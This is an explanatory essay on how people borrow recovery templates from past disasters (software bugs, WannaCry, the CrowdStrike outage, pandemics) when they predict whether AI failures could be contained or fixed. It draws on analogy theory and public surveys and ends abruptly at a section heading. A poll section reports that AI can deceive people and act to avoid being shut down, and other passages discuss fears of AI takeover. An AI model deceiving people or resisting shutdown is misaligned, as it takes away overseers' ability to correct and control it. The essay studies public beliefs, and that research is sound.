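# How Past Disasters Shape Public Beliefs About Recovering from AI Failures

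## What a recovery template is and how such beliefs are studied

Public beliefs about recovery from AI failures are people's expectations about who would notice a serious failure, whether anyone could stop it, and how fully things would return to their earlier state. Few people have lived through a large AI failure, so people tend to reason from disasters they know, such as software faults, cyberattacks, epidemics and reactor accidents. Psychologists, risk researchers and political scientists have each studied parts of this habit, mostly in fields other than AI.

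Suppose thousands of companies use one AI system to handle payments. It starts sending money to the wrong accounts, and copies of it keep running on machines its developer does not control. One newspaper calls this a bug. Its readers will probably expect engineers to find the fault, release a patch (a change that removes a known fault from software already in use) and get payments back to normal within days. Another newspaper reports the same facts but calls the event an outbreak. Its readers are more likely to expect a rising count of affected machines, weeks of disconnected machines, a long wait for a remedy and perhaps a low level of trouble that never goes away. The first outcome depends on a developer who can find the fault and reach every copy, while the second depends on isolation slowing the spread until a remedy arrives.

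### Recovery and its five stages

A recovery template is a pattern of how a past kind of disaster ended, which people use to predict how a new kind would end. It is part of a mental model, a person's working beliefs about what causes a hazard, how it unfolds and what can stop it. The familiar event is called the source case, and the unfamiliar one is called the target. People use the template to estimate recoverability, meaning how far, how fast and at what cost they can restore the earlier state after a failure.

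"Recovery" covers several different achievements, and it helps to separate five stages.

| Stage | What happens | After a software bug | In an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the failure and recognises what it is | Users report errors | Doctors report unusual cases |
| Containment | Someone stops the failure from spreading, before or without repairing its cause | The operator takes the service offline | Health authorities isolate the sick |
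| Repair | Someone removes the cause or makes it harmless | Engineers install a patch | Vaccination makes people immune |
| Restoration | People get back what the failure took from them | Staff reload lost data from backups | Schools and hospitals resume normal work |
| Learning | Institutions change so that a repeat is less likely or less harmful | The company adds a test before each release | Governments improve disease monitoring |

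A recovery can complete some stages without others. Isolation can end an epidemic of a disease that has no cure, and a patch can close the hole through which thieves copied medical records while the thieves still have the records. So a person who says "they would fix it" may be thinking of a switched-off server, a corrected program or a full return to normal life, and researchers cannot tell which from a survey question about "fixing". The five stages are an analyst's tool for comparing templates, and people need not think in these steps.

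### How an analogy supplies an ending

Reasoning by analogy runs through a sequence. A person recalls an old case, lines its parts up with the parts of the new one, carries something across, and sometimes checks whether it fits. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, gave formal rules for the middle of this sequence. Write b for an object in the source case and t for its counterpart in the target. An attribute A describes a single object, a relation R links two or more objects, and a higher-order relation R′ links relations to each other, as "causes" does. The rules are then:

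1. Discard attributes: A(b₁) does not become A(t₁).
2. Try to keep relations: R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
3. Prefer relations that belong to a connected system: R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)] becomes R′[R₁(t₁, t₂), R₂(t₃, t₄)].

Gentner's main example is the comparison of an atom to the solar system. Listeners carry over the idea that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not the fact that the sun is yellow. "More massive than" and "hotter than" both relate the sun to a planet, but listeners carry over only the first. Mass belongs to a system with force, distance and motion, in which a change to one affects the others, while temperature is not part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle.

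A recovery template is a connected system of causal relations. With a bug, the fault causes the errors, the patch removes the fault, and removing the fault ends the errors. A person who believes that a fault caused an AI system's errors therefore has a reason to believe that a patch would remove the fault and end the errors. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) explains that when the source case has something that the matching structure in the target lacks, people project it onto the target as a candidate inference. A disaster still under way has such a gap, because it has a cause and a course but no ending yet.

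People may then evaluate the inference. According to Gentner, it must be structurally consistent and must not contradict what they already know about the target. If they have a goal, the inference should also be relevant to it. The theory implies that someone who knows little about how AI systems work knows few facts that could rule out an ending borrowed from ordinary software, but this is not a finding about AI.

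Holyoak and Thagard (1997), in *The Analogical Mind*, divide analogical reasoning into access, mapping, inference and learning. Their example can be read as a small recovery template. A two-year-old boy was used to his mother kissing his bumps better, and when she said that her own hand hurt, he offered to kiss it. He had matched her to himself as the injured person, and himself to her as the one who helps, and then applied the same cure. Such a match is shaped by how similar the elements are, how consistently their roles line up, and the reasoner's purpose. None of these is a strict rule, and they can conflict.

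Holyoak and Thagard recount an experiment from the 1991 Gulf War in which Barbara Spellman and Holyoak asked students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler, and then to name the Second World War counterparts of Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United States and President George Bush. Most students who knew the basic history gave one of two coherent sets of answers. Either Bush was Roosevelt and the United States was itself, or Bush was Churchill and the United States was Great Britain. In a second study, other students first read a short history of the Second World War. Every version was accurate, but some emphasized Churchill and Britain and others emphasized Roosevelt and America, and this shifted which set of answers the students gave.

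People who name the same source case may take different recovery templates from it. For example, someone who remembers COVID-19 mainly for its vaccines and someone who remembers it for repeated waves of infection could reasonably expect opposite endings to an AI failure.

### Which past events come to mind

Retrieval is the weakest step. In early laboratory studies, people recalled cases that looked like a new problem on the surface but mostly failed to recall cases that shared its causal structure. Critics objected that memorising stories for an experimenter is unlike ordinary remembering. Gentner describes a 2015 study by Máximo Trench and Ricardo Minervino that met this objection by using popular films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Participants read scenarios whose plots paralleled the films and had to build a persuasive analogy. Seventy percent retrieved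 and used the film when the scenario also resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 percent when it did not.

The result matters less where surface and structure go together, as they often do in ordinary life, and for people with expertise in a field, who get better at recalling cases by structure alone. Still, it gives a reason to expect that software faults and hacking will come readily to mind for AI, whether or not the causes match, because all three involve computers. An epidemic looks nothing like a computer program, so people would have to recall it through a shared relation, such as spread from host to host.

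Personal and national history also matter. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, reviews why politicians compare the present with some past events rather than others. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, Mumford lists three sources of these comparisons: first-hand experience, events that marked a generation as it came of age, and the most recent war. Mumford adds events so notorious that every generation knows them, such as the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler. People appear to choose comparisons for pandemics in a similar way. *The Role of Analogies in Crisis Decision Making* notes that people often compared the 2020 coronavirus crisis with the 1918 influenza epidemic, and one country's management of the disease with another's.

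In one of Mumford's examples, the choice of a historical comparison was partly a choice about how long people should expect the trouble to last. On the day after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush was frustrated that advisers were thinking of the Gulf War, which had been short and spectacular. He wanted the public to prepare for a long war and referred to Vietnam.

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong gave the fullest account of what leaders get from such comparisons. In *Analogies at War* (1992), a study of the American decision to intervene in Vietnam in 1965, Khong argued that an analogy helps a decision maker answer six diagnostic questions:

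- What kind of situation is this?
- What is at stake?
- What response does it call for?
- How likely is each option to succeed?
- Is the option morally right?
- What dangers come with it?

In Khong's account, the Korean War was the most influential source case. It led President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers to think that American troops in Vietnam could hold off an attack from the north, but also to fear that too much force might bring China into the war. The comparison was therefore relevant to both whether to intervene and how much force to use. For the failing payment system, comparing the failure to an outbreak would describe the situation (something is spreading) and imply a response (isolate it). Beliefs about recovery mostly affect the estimates of success and danger, because a person who expects a repair to work has less reason to pay for other options.

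Khong studied a small group of officials who left extensive records of their deliberations. The public leaves no such records, so researchers have to find other ways to learn what people believe.

### Interviewing people about a hazard

The best-developed way to study such beliefs is the mental models method, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created for communicating about risk. In the method's manual, *Risk Communication*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2002) object that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear without first finding out what the public already believes and what it needs to know to make the decisions it faces.

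Researchers first pool what experts know in an influence diagram, a chart in which each node is a factor and an arrow from one node to another means that knowing the first should change one's prediction of the second. For an AI failure, the nodes might include the time until someone notices, the number of copies running, and the developer's access to them, with arrows leading towards the total harm. The researchers then interview members of the public on the diagram's topics, using open-ended questions so that people can answer in their own words and bring up things that no expert thought of. Next, they give a larger sample a structured questionnaire, called a confirmatory survey, to measure how common each belief from the interviews is. Finally, they draft a message that addresses the important gaps and errors, and test it before release, often by asking readers to say their thoughts aloud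 as they read.

Interviews about radon, a radioactive gas that can collect in houses, show why this matters for beliefs about recovery. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Kara Morgan and Fischhoff, 2023) reports that interviewees thought radon was a long-lasting contaminant, like the poisons at abandoned industrial waste sites, although householders can readily fix the problem. They understood the hazard roughly correctly but were too pessimistic about recovery, apparently because they had borrowed their expectations from another kind of pollution. A borrowed template can therefore make people too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

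The interviews can also fill gaps in the experts' knowledge. In Kenya, experts could not see why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The experts had not known that consumers feared the chemical and did not want to buy treated birds.

The evidence that the full procedure works is weaker than its reputation suggests. A scoping review, *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, searched the literature in February 2014 and found more than 100 papers that applied the method, but only 12 had tested a finished message against a control. All 12 reported some benefit, most often in knowledge, but only five assigned participants at random and only four tested the message on its intended audience. These limitations cast more doubt on the messages than on the interviews and surveys, which are the parts needed to find out what people believe.

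The method assumes that the experts' model is more accurate than the public's and can serve as the standard. That assumption is reasonable for radon but harder to defend for AI, because experts disagree about whether anyone could contain or reverse a severe AI failure. Parts of the experts' diagram would therefore be contested, and a researcher could not score every departure from it as an error.

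### What ratings of dread reveal about recovery

The psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues used a more quantitative approach called the psychometric paradigm. Participants rate many hazards on the same numerical scales, such as how voluntary the exposure is, how new the risk is and how much dread it causes. Researchers then reduce the scales to a few dimensions using factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups scales whose ratings rise and fall together. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) placed 81 hazards on two dimensions derived from 18 characteristics. Dread risk combines dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. Unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions.

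"Controllable" and "easily reduced," both part of the dread dimension, are the scales most closely related to recovery. The scale for risk to future generations, also part of dread, relates to how long the damage lasts. The scales for observability and delayed effects, part of unknown risk, relate to detection. But none of these scales measures beliefs about how completely people could restore the earlier state or how long that would take. "Controllable" is also ambiguous, since a person may call a hazard controllable because people can prevent accidents or because they can limit the damage afterward.

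Slovic found that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated. Control is one component of dread, so beliefs about recovery may explain some of this demand. The finding cannot show that they do, because the dread score also includes fatality, unfairness and fear. How frightening or severe a hazard is does not determine whether it can be stopped or undone.

### From source case to policy preference

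Ex ante oversight policies are rules and checks that apply before harm occurs, such as a law that forbids the sale of a new drug until a regulator approves it. Ex post correction is action taken after harm occurs, such as a carmaker's recall of vehicles with faulty brakes. Most industries are subject to both, so the practical question is how much people want to rely on each. Their beliefs don't determine which mix would serve them best, because that depends on how burdensome prevention is and how severe the harm would be.

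The proposed chain from past disasters to these preferences has three parts:

**source case → recovery belief → policy preference**

A person who thinks of an AI failure as a kind of bug may expect a quick and complete repair, and so see less need for approval before release. This involves two separate empirical claims. The first is that the source case, here software bugs, changes what people expect at one or more of the five stages. The second is that this expectation changes what they want from government, which could be false even if the first claim is true. Someone may be confident that engineers would repair a system and still want it tested beforehand because of the harm it could do before the repair.

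A comparison can also affect policy views without changing beliefs about recovery. A comparison with a reactor accident, for example, might raise support for regulation through fear or anger at a company. Policy views can also shape the choice of comparison. Mumford argues that since the start of the "War on Terror" political leaders have increasingly used analogies to justify policies for ideological reasons, and less to work out what to do. A member of the public who already opposes regulation could likewise settle on the bug comparison because it suits that view. Researchers cannot tell which came first from a survey that finds the two together.

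Experiments that randomly assign the source case help establish whether the comparison came before the belief. To test the whole causal chain, they would also have to measure what people expect at each stage of recovery and vary those expectations while holding the source case fixed. No published study appears to have done all of this for AI.

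## What people say would happen if AI went wrong

If people expect an AI failure to end the way a pandemic or a cyberattack ended, some of them should say so when researchers ask them about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. It groups the findings into six themes: awareness and use, general sentiment, risks and benefits, regulation, particular applications, and differences between groups of people. Recovery from failure is not a separate theme, though a question about it could fall under one of these six.

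Newer work on catastrophic risk has much the same focus. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, which covered how large people thought the risk was, how confident they were, and how much priority the problem deserved. The answers concern whether a disaster will happen and how much it matters, so they don't show whether people expect a quick recovery or none.

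The evidence on recovery comes from questions about other topics, such as why people dismiss a warning, what AI resembles, and what could go wrong with a chatbot.

### Where people rank AI among other dangers

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample of 1,101 US adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, with some explanations counted under more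 than one.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

These shares describe a dissenting minority rather than the public as a whole. About 30 people raised the control theme, which is the closest to a belief about recovery. Most of them thought that a machine that people build and program must remain under their control, and a few expected regulation to keep it there. One person argued that companies can clearly control what AI does, because they have managed to filter out illegal and sexual content. Another, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, could not see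 why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off".

That last comment states a belief about recovery more plainly than anything else in the published answers. It covers only containment, not repairing the system or undoing what it had already done, and its author sounds more puzzled than confident.

The 8.8 percent could understate how common such beliefs are. Many respondents saw no need to worry now because AI could not yet cause extinction. Rethink Priorities points out that this reasoning needs further premises, one of which might be that people could respond quickly enough to solve the problem in time. That is a strong belief about recovery, but the coders counted only what a comment stated explicitly, so anyone who assumed it without saying so would appear under "not yet" and not under "control". The researchers also did not formally code the comments of people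 who agreed with the statement, some of whom may be just as sure that AI could be switched off.

Many of the dissenters disputed the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote, and another called pandemics and resource wars much more realistic threats. Climate change came up often as a more urgent problem. In the published comments, respondents used pandemics to judge how serious, likely or urgent a danger is. Although the statement made the pandemic comparison explicitly, nobody in those comments used it to predict how an AI disaster would end, and nobody mentioned vaccines, lockdowns or how long the last pandemic took to end.

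One respondent did reason from past technologies. This person thought AI needed control "like nuclear weapons", and that social media had run amok because technology companies were not accountable for what they had made. If people learned from such mistakes, the respondent wrote, they could control AI and use it for good. This respondent treated social media as a failure that nobody fixed, and took from it the lesson to keep better control next time.

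Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the real reasons for their views and may make up plausible ones when asked. The sample was also unweighted. AI systems have become far more capable since 2023, so the "not yet" share is probably the most outdated figure.

An older survey shows a similar ranking. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked Americans to rate 15 potential global risks. Most of the risks received ratings from roughly 600 people. Higher scores on the impact scale mean greater harm.

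| Risk | Mean likelihood | Mean impact |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only failure to address climate change had a lower impact score. The same respondents rated "critical AI systems failure" the least important of 13 AI governance challenges, which included surveillance, hiring bias and autonomous weapons.

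These figures predate both COVID-19 and ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. They do show that respondents distinguished AI from cyberattacks and disease. But, like Slovic's ratings of dread, an impact score does not show whether a person expects full recovery or permanent losses.

### What people compare AI to

A more open approach is to let people choose their own comparisons. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, recruited about 1,000 Americans a month through Prolific, for twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. They asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, and participants completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". After removing answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, the researchers had 11,790 usable metaphors. Software grouped similar answers, and the team merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors:

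- **10 percent each:** a tool, a brain
- **7 to 9 percent each:** a search engine, an assistant, a robot, a computer
- **4 to 5 percent each:** a library, a force that shapes the future, a genie, a mirror, a child
- **2 to 3 percent each:** a synthesizer (something that combines elements into something new), a teacher, a friend, a life form, an animal, an unexplored realm
- **1 percent or less each:** a god, a character from folklore, a thief

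None of the 20 is a disaster. There is no epidemic, hack or reactor accident on the list, and no software fault either.

Comparisons of AI to a child or an animal come closest to implying repair. One participant wrote that AI is like a child that needs to learn, and another compared it to teaching a dog tricks with rewards. Someone who pictures AI this way might expect people to correct bad behaviour gradually, through further training while the system keeps working, rather than with a patch. But the participants were explaining how AI learns, not how to repair it, and some of the animal comparisons were less reassuring. One was to a tame wolf that could be dangerous, and another to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite.

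Tools, search engines and computers together make up about a quarter of the metaphors. People are used to having such things repaired, so those who use these metaphors might believe that engineers could fix AI too. This is an inference, because Cheng and colleagues measured trust in AI and willingness to use it, not expectations about failure. The computer metaphor also became less common over the study period, while comparisons to a teacher, friend or assistant became more common.

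Some of the other metaphors suggest there would be no recovery. The robot group includes references to the Terminator, the killer machine from the films, and the researchers describe the life-form group as things that can grow, potentially beyond human control.

The study shows that people rarely think of AI itself as a catastrophe, but the absence of disasters from its 20 groups of metaphors is weaker evidence of how they would picture an AI catastrophe. A pandemic is an event and AI is a technology, so "a pandemic" would be an odd answer to a question about how AI works. The same person might find it a natural answer to a question about how an AI failure would spread. A few disasters could also be among the roughly 1,160 usable metaphors that fitted none of the groups.

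### The failures people have in mind

In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans in August 2025 about failures of an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They used 24 scenarios, many based on real incidents. Half the participants read only how someone was using Waso, for example to find a nut-free recipe for a friend with an allergy, and said what could go wrong. The other half also read about the failure, in this case a recipe that included a cereal containing nuts. Everyone then described a possible consequence and rated how likely it was.

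When participants had to come up with a failure themselves, they mostly thought of bad answers. About 28 percent of responses mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, and 27 percent mentioned hallucination, in which an AI system presents false information as fact. Few people mentioned malicious use, although it is common in reports of real incidents.

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can notice the mistake, check it and ask again. When Li and colleagues asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI, 11.6 percent of participants named users, often because users can verify what a chatbot tells them. People may therefore judge AI failures by analogy with small errors they have already caught and corrected, not only with disasters. The Rethink Priorities respondent who trusted companies because their content filters work reasoned similarly, from a small success to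 a large one. No study has tested how common this reasoning is, but it would favour optimism, since people cannot remember correcting errors they never noticed.

Participants also recognised that some harms are permanent. In one scenario, Waso tells the owner of a dog with diarrhoea that the animal is at the end of its life and recommends euthanasia. Of the 20 people who read this version, 12 named loss of life as a consequence. One participant who had used AI for recipes would not do so for a guest with a nut allergy, because a mistake "could be life and death".

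When participants were asked who should "address" potential harms, the most common answer was regulators and government bodies (48.9 percent), closely followed by AI companies (46.7 percent). One participant wrote of the companies, "They built it." But "address" could mean preventing harms or cleaning up afterwards, and the rest of the questionnaire does not show which people meant. It had no questions about who would notice a failure, whether anyone could stop it, how long a repair would take or what would be permanently lost.

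The sample was also unusually familiar with AI. About 93 percent of participants had used a generative AI tool, and 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey that Li and colleagues cite. People who have used chatbots less may have seen fewer small errors to reason from, and may rely more on films and news.

### Confidence in the off switch

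Specialists often say the public believes that someone could simply turn a dangerous AI off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls this "a common response" to concerns about advanced AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one of the AI experts asked to name the top misconception about catastrophic risk answered, "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". Both are impressions of what other people think, with no measurement to support them.

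The closest thing to a measurement is a poll for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports answers from 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. The pollsters asked whether AI already had each of various abilities, would gain it within some number of years, or would never have it. Just under half of respondents knew that AI can already deceive people, and even fewer knew that it can take action to avoid being shut down.

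So most Americans were unaware of a fact that counts against the off switch, but this does not mean that most of them trusted it. The pollsters counted respondents as wrong if they were unsure or expected AI to gain the ability within two or three years, and neither answer shows much confidence in the switch.

Other answers in the same poll point towards worry. The pollsters described "superhuman AI", meaning systems far better than the best humans at almost all mental tasks, and listed some of its risks. Two-thirds of respondents (66 percent) considered the risk of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to develop it. Among people who did well on the questions about current abilities, the figure was 77 percent, and among those who did badly it was 52 percent. Since the pollsters supplied the risk, this does not show that people would have thought of it themselves. Still, it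 is hard to reconcile with a public that is broadly sure of the switch. One possibility is that people expect to be able to turn off the chatbots they know but not a much more capable system, in which case a question about "AI" in general would mix two different beliefs. (The poll also asked about policy, which a later section covers.)

### Mindsets about blame and control

Interviews can get at assumptions that people do not put into a survey answer. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, looks for what it calls cultural mindsets, or patterns of thinking that people take for granted. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes four of them:

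- **AI as innovation.** Technology exists to make life easier, so it is basically good.
- **AI versus humans.** AI is a separate force that opposes people and may replace them.
- **AI as a consumer product.** AI is something that some people can afford and others cannot.
- **Bad actors, not rigged systems.** AI is an objective tool, so any harm must be the fault of whoever misused it.

The bad-actor mindset has the clearest implication for recovery. According to FrameWorks, people who think this way see harm from AI as a departure from the norm. They blame the user rather than the technology, the company or the market, and they tend to underestimate the need for government regulation. Although FrameWorks does not draw this conclusion, the mindset easily leads to the belief that stopping the culprit would restore normal conditions, which is closer to how a crime ends than how an epidemic does.

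The idea of AI versus humans leads to a much bleaker prediction, because it makes AI look more independent of people than it is. Some participants in FrameWorks' research believed that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over", in which case there may be nobody left who can repair anything. FrameWorks stresses that everyone holds several mindsets at once, even conflicting ones, so the same person might blame a scammer for a faked video and fear a machine takeover in the same conversation. That person's prediction would then depend on how the question described the failure.

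FrameWorks held 25 interviews of about two hours each in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT, for an earlier edition of this work. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating about the Social Implications of AI* (2021) explains that the interviewers asked what AI is and how society uses it, then asked about the consequences of using it in policing, child welfare or health care. Those topics give people reason to talk about unfair decisions, but little reason to describe a sudden breakdown or how it would end. FrameWorks reports that new interviews had stopped revealing further patterns by the 25th, but that applies only to the subjects it raised.

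### The comparisons experts make

Experts use a wider and more alarming range of comparisons than the public does. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies from expert, policy and public debate and noted what each emphasises to policymakers. Many overlap with the public's metaphors, including the tool, brain, robot, animal and mirror. But Maas also lists weapons of mass destruction, a toxin in society, a demon and an "algorithmic black swan", meaning a source of rare and unforeseen disasters. Cheng and colleagues' language analysis found that every metaphor in the public's list except the thief was warm on average.

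Most of the 55 analogies in the collection describe what AI is or does, and don't address how a failure would end. A few come close to a template for recovery. Describing AI as software draws attention to the likelihood of bugs, and describing it as a vulnerable attack surface draws attention to hacking. The comparison with nuclear weapons is about arms races and the spread of the technology between states, and has little to do with shutting down a damaged reactor. None of the analogies compares AI to a pandemic.

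Maas discusses one comparison in which it matters whether the problem can be fixed afterwards. When developers debate whether to publish AI models that others could misuse, some compare AI to computer security, where revealing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders fix it. Maas objects that the weaknesses AI exploits may lie in society, where they can be much harder to "patch", or impossible. Here an expert explicitly disputes the idea that recovery from AI failures would follow an earlier pattern, but the published research on the public contains nothing comparable.

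### Which templates have evidence behind them

The table separates endings that members of the public have described from endings that others have only presumed they expect.

| Expected ending | Evidence from the public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control of the AI or switch it off | About 30 comments in the Rethink Priorities study, one of them about shutting it off | Documented, but nobody knows how common it is |
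| AI takes over and nobody can reverse it | Terminator metaphors, FrameWorks participants, and worry about control in the Bryson Gillette poll | Documented, partly in answers to prompts |
| Someone stops the culprit and life returns to normal | The bad-actor mindset | The blame is documented, the ending is inferred |
| People train the AI to behave better | Child and animal metaphors | The metaphor is documented, the ending is inferred |
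| Engineers patch a bug | Tool and computer metaphors, and frequent mentions of wrong answers | Presumed |
| Defenders clean up, as after a cyberattack | None | Presumed |
| Isolation and then a remedy, as in a pandemic | Comments that use pandemics only to judge how serious AI is | Presumed |
| Operators shut down a damaged plant, as after a reactor accident | None | Presumed |

The two documented accounts of how an AI failure would end contradict each other, and neither comes from a past disaster. One rests on a general idea of what machines are, and the other comes at least partly from films. Of the models people are presumed to reason from, the software bug has the best indirect support, because many people already think of AI as a kind of computer and of its failures as errors. The pandemic has less support. The CAIS statement named it alongside nuclear war, and the dissenters who mentioned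 it in the published comments used it to argue that AI was a smaller or less urgent danger.

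## AI failure as a software bug or cyberattack

Comparing an AI failure to a software bug is comforting because engineers often fix bugs quickly and completely. Cyberattacks are similar in that many attackers get in through a software flaw that defenders then patch, although an attack, unlike an ordinary bug, has a culprit. How well either comparison predicts the outcome of an AI failure depends on what patching requires.

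### The seven steps of a patch

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice, and one of them reports it. An engineer tries the same purchase and reproduces the double charge by pressing the "pay" button twice quickly. The engineer traces this to the program never checking whether a customer has already paid for an order, and adds the check. Tests confirm that a double press now produces one charge and that ordinary purchases still work. The company then sends the corrected program to every machine that runs the shop, and each machine installs it.

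A trained AI model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a training process adjusts little by little until the model's outputs score well. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but nobody writes the weights, so the model has no line of code where a check is missing.

| Step | What it presupposes | Does a trained model meet this? |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Someone recognises the behaviour as a fault | Often for a wrong answer, less often for flattery or for actions that nobody watches |
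| Reproduce | The same conditions bring the fault back | Partly, because small changes in wording can change the output and most providers add some randomness |
| Locate | The fault is in a particular place that an engineer can find | Rarely, because behaviour comes from the combined effect of a vast amount of training |
| Fix | An engineer can change the fault and leave everything else alone | Rarely, because further training can shift other behaviour too |
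| Test | Passing the tests is good evidence about untested cases | Weakly, because users can phrase requests in endless ways |
| Distribute | Someone can reach every copy | Yes if the developer runs every copy, no if anyone can download the model |
| Install | Each machine can accept the fix, and its owner wants it | Yes if the developer runs every copy, otherwise it is up to each owner |

### When a patch does not end the trouble

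Distribution and installation often go wrong even with ordinary software. On May 12, 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, locking people out of their machines and demanding a ransom. It badly disrupted England's National Health Service (NHS). *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes what happened there.

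Microsoft had issued a patch in March 2017, about two months before the WannaCry attack, according to a law firm's commentary, Penningtons' *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*. NHS Digital, the health service's technology body, sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to patch their systems. Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the update. The health department had no formal way to check whether organisations had followed the advice. NHS Digital had inspected cyber-security at 88 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. None passed, but NHS Digital had no power to make them fix anything.

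On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a kill switch that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices, but vulnerable machines stayed vulnerable until someone updated them. The attack had already affected at least 80 NHS trusts (press reports often give 81). It locked 34 of them out of devices. The other 46 reported disruption without infection, in some cases because staff had shut down systems as a precaution. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,000. Two hospitals were still diverting emergency patients four days later. Engineers had produced a patch before the attack began, so WannaCry does not fit the belief that a cyberattack ends when a patch is ready.

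In the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, the engineers worked fast, but it made little difference for millions of machines. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on July 19 and reversed it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines.

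Some computers kept crashing before they could receive the correction. For these, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave a manual workaround. Someone had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down way of running Windows, and delete the faulty file. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* reports that airlines were still recovering the next day.

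The fault had cut off the route for delivering the fix. Something similar happened during the WannaCry attack, when many local NHS organisations could not email national bodies because their systems were infected or their staff had switched email off. A recovery template that includes only the flaw and the patch omits this kind of damage to the means of repair.

CrowdStrike used an automatic tool to check updates before release, but a bug in that tool let the faulty file through. The company trusted the tool partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked.

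### True beliefs about software that mislead about AI

Some people who work with computers argue that the public's understanding of bugs, which is broadly correct, becomes a handicap when people apply it to AI. After decades of experience with faulty software, most people know that a bug can do serious harm and that engineers can fix it, even if the work is slow and expensive. The argument picks out several beliefs that are reasonable for ordinary programs and wrong for trained models:

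- **Faults come from mistakes in the code.** In a model, bad behaviour usually comes from the training data, and often from the combined effect of a great many examples.
- **Careful reading will find the fault.** FineWeb, a public collection of training text, contains about 11 trillion words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 85,000 years to get through it.
- **A fixed fault stays fixed.** After retraining a model, a developer knows only that the bad behaviour no longer appears for the prompts someone has tried. A different prompt may bring it back.
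- **The same input gives the same output.** A question mark or a missing capital letter can change a model's answer.
- **Developers can build to a specification.** They can train a model to write better code, but they cannot guarantee that it will never help anyone commit a crime. Users sometimes discover abilities that the developer did not know about.

The point about fixed faults matters most for recovery because it concerns how anyone could know that a repair worked. The engineer at the online shop can explain why the double charge will not return, while a model's developer can usually show only that the model passed certain tests.

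Other parts of the argument go too far. It overstates how tidy ordinary software is, as the CrowdStrike outage shows. Large networks of interacting programs can also fail in ways that engineers struggle to reproduce. Many problems with AI products are in the conventional code around the model, which engineers can patch in the usual way. Developers also sometimes learn a good deal about why a model misbehaved.

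The argument also assumes that the public thinks of AI failures as being like software bugs, which no survey has established. Respondents who told Rethink Priorities that people would keep control of AI mostly gave a different reason, that people build and program the machines. Someone who thinks this way could learn how training differs from programming and still be just as confident that people would keep control.

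### A model that was back to normal within days

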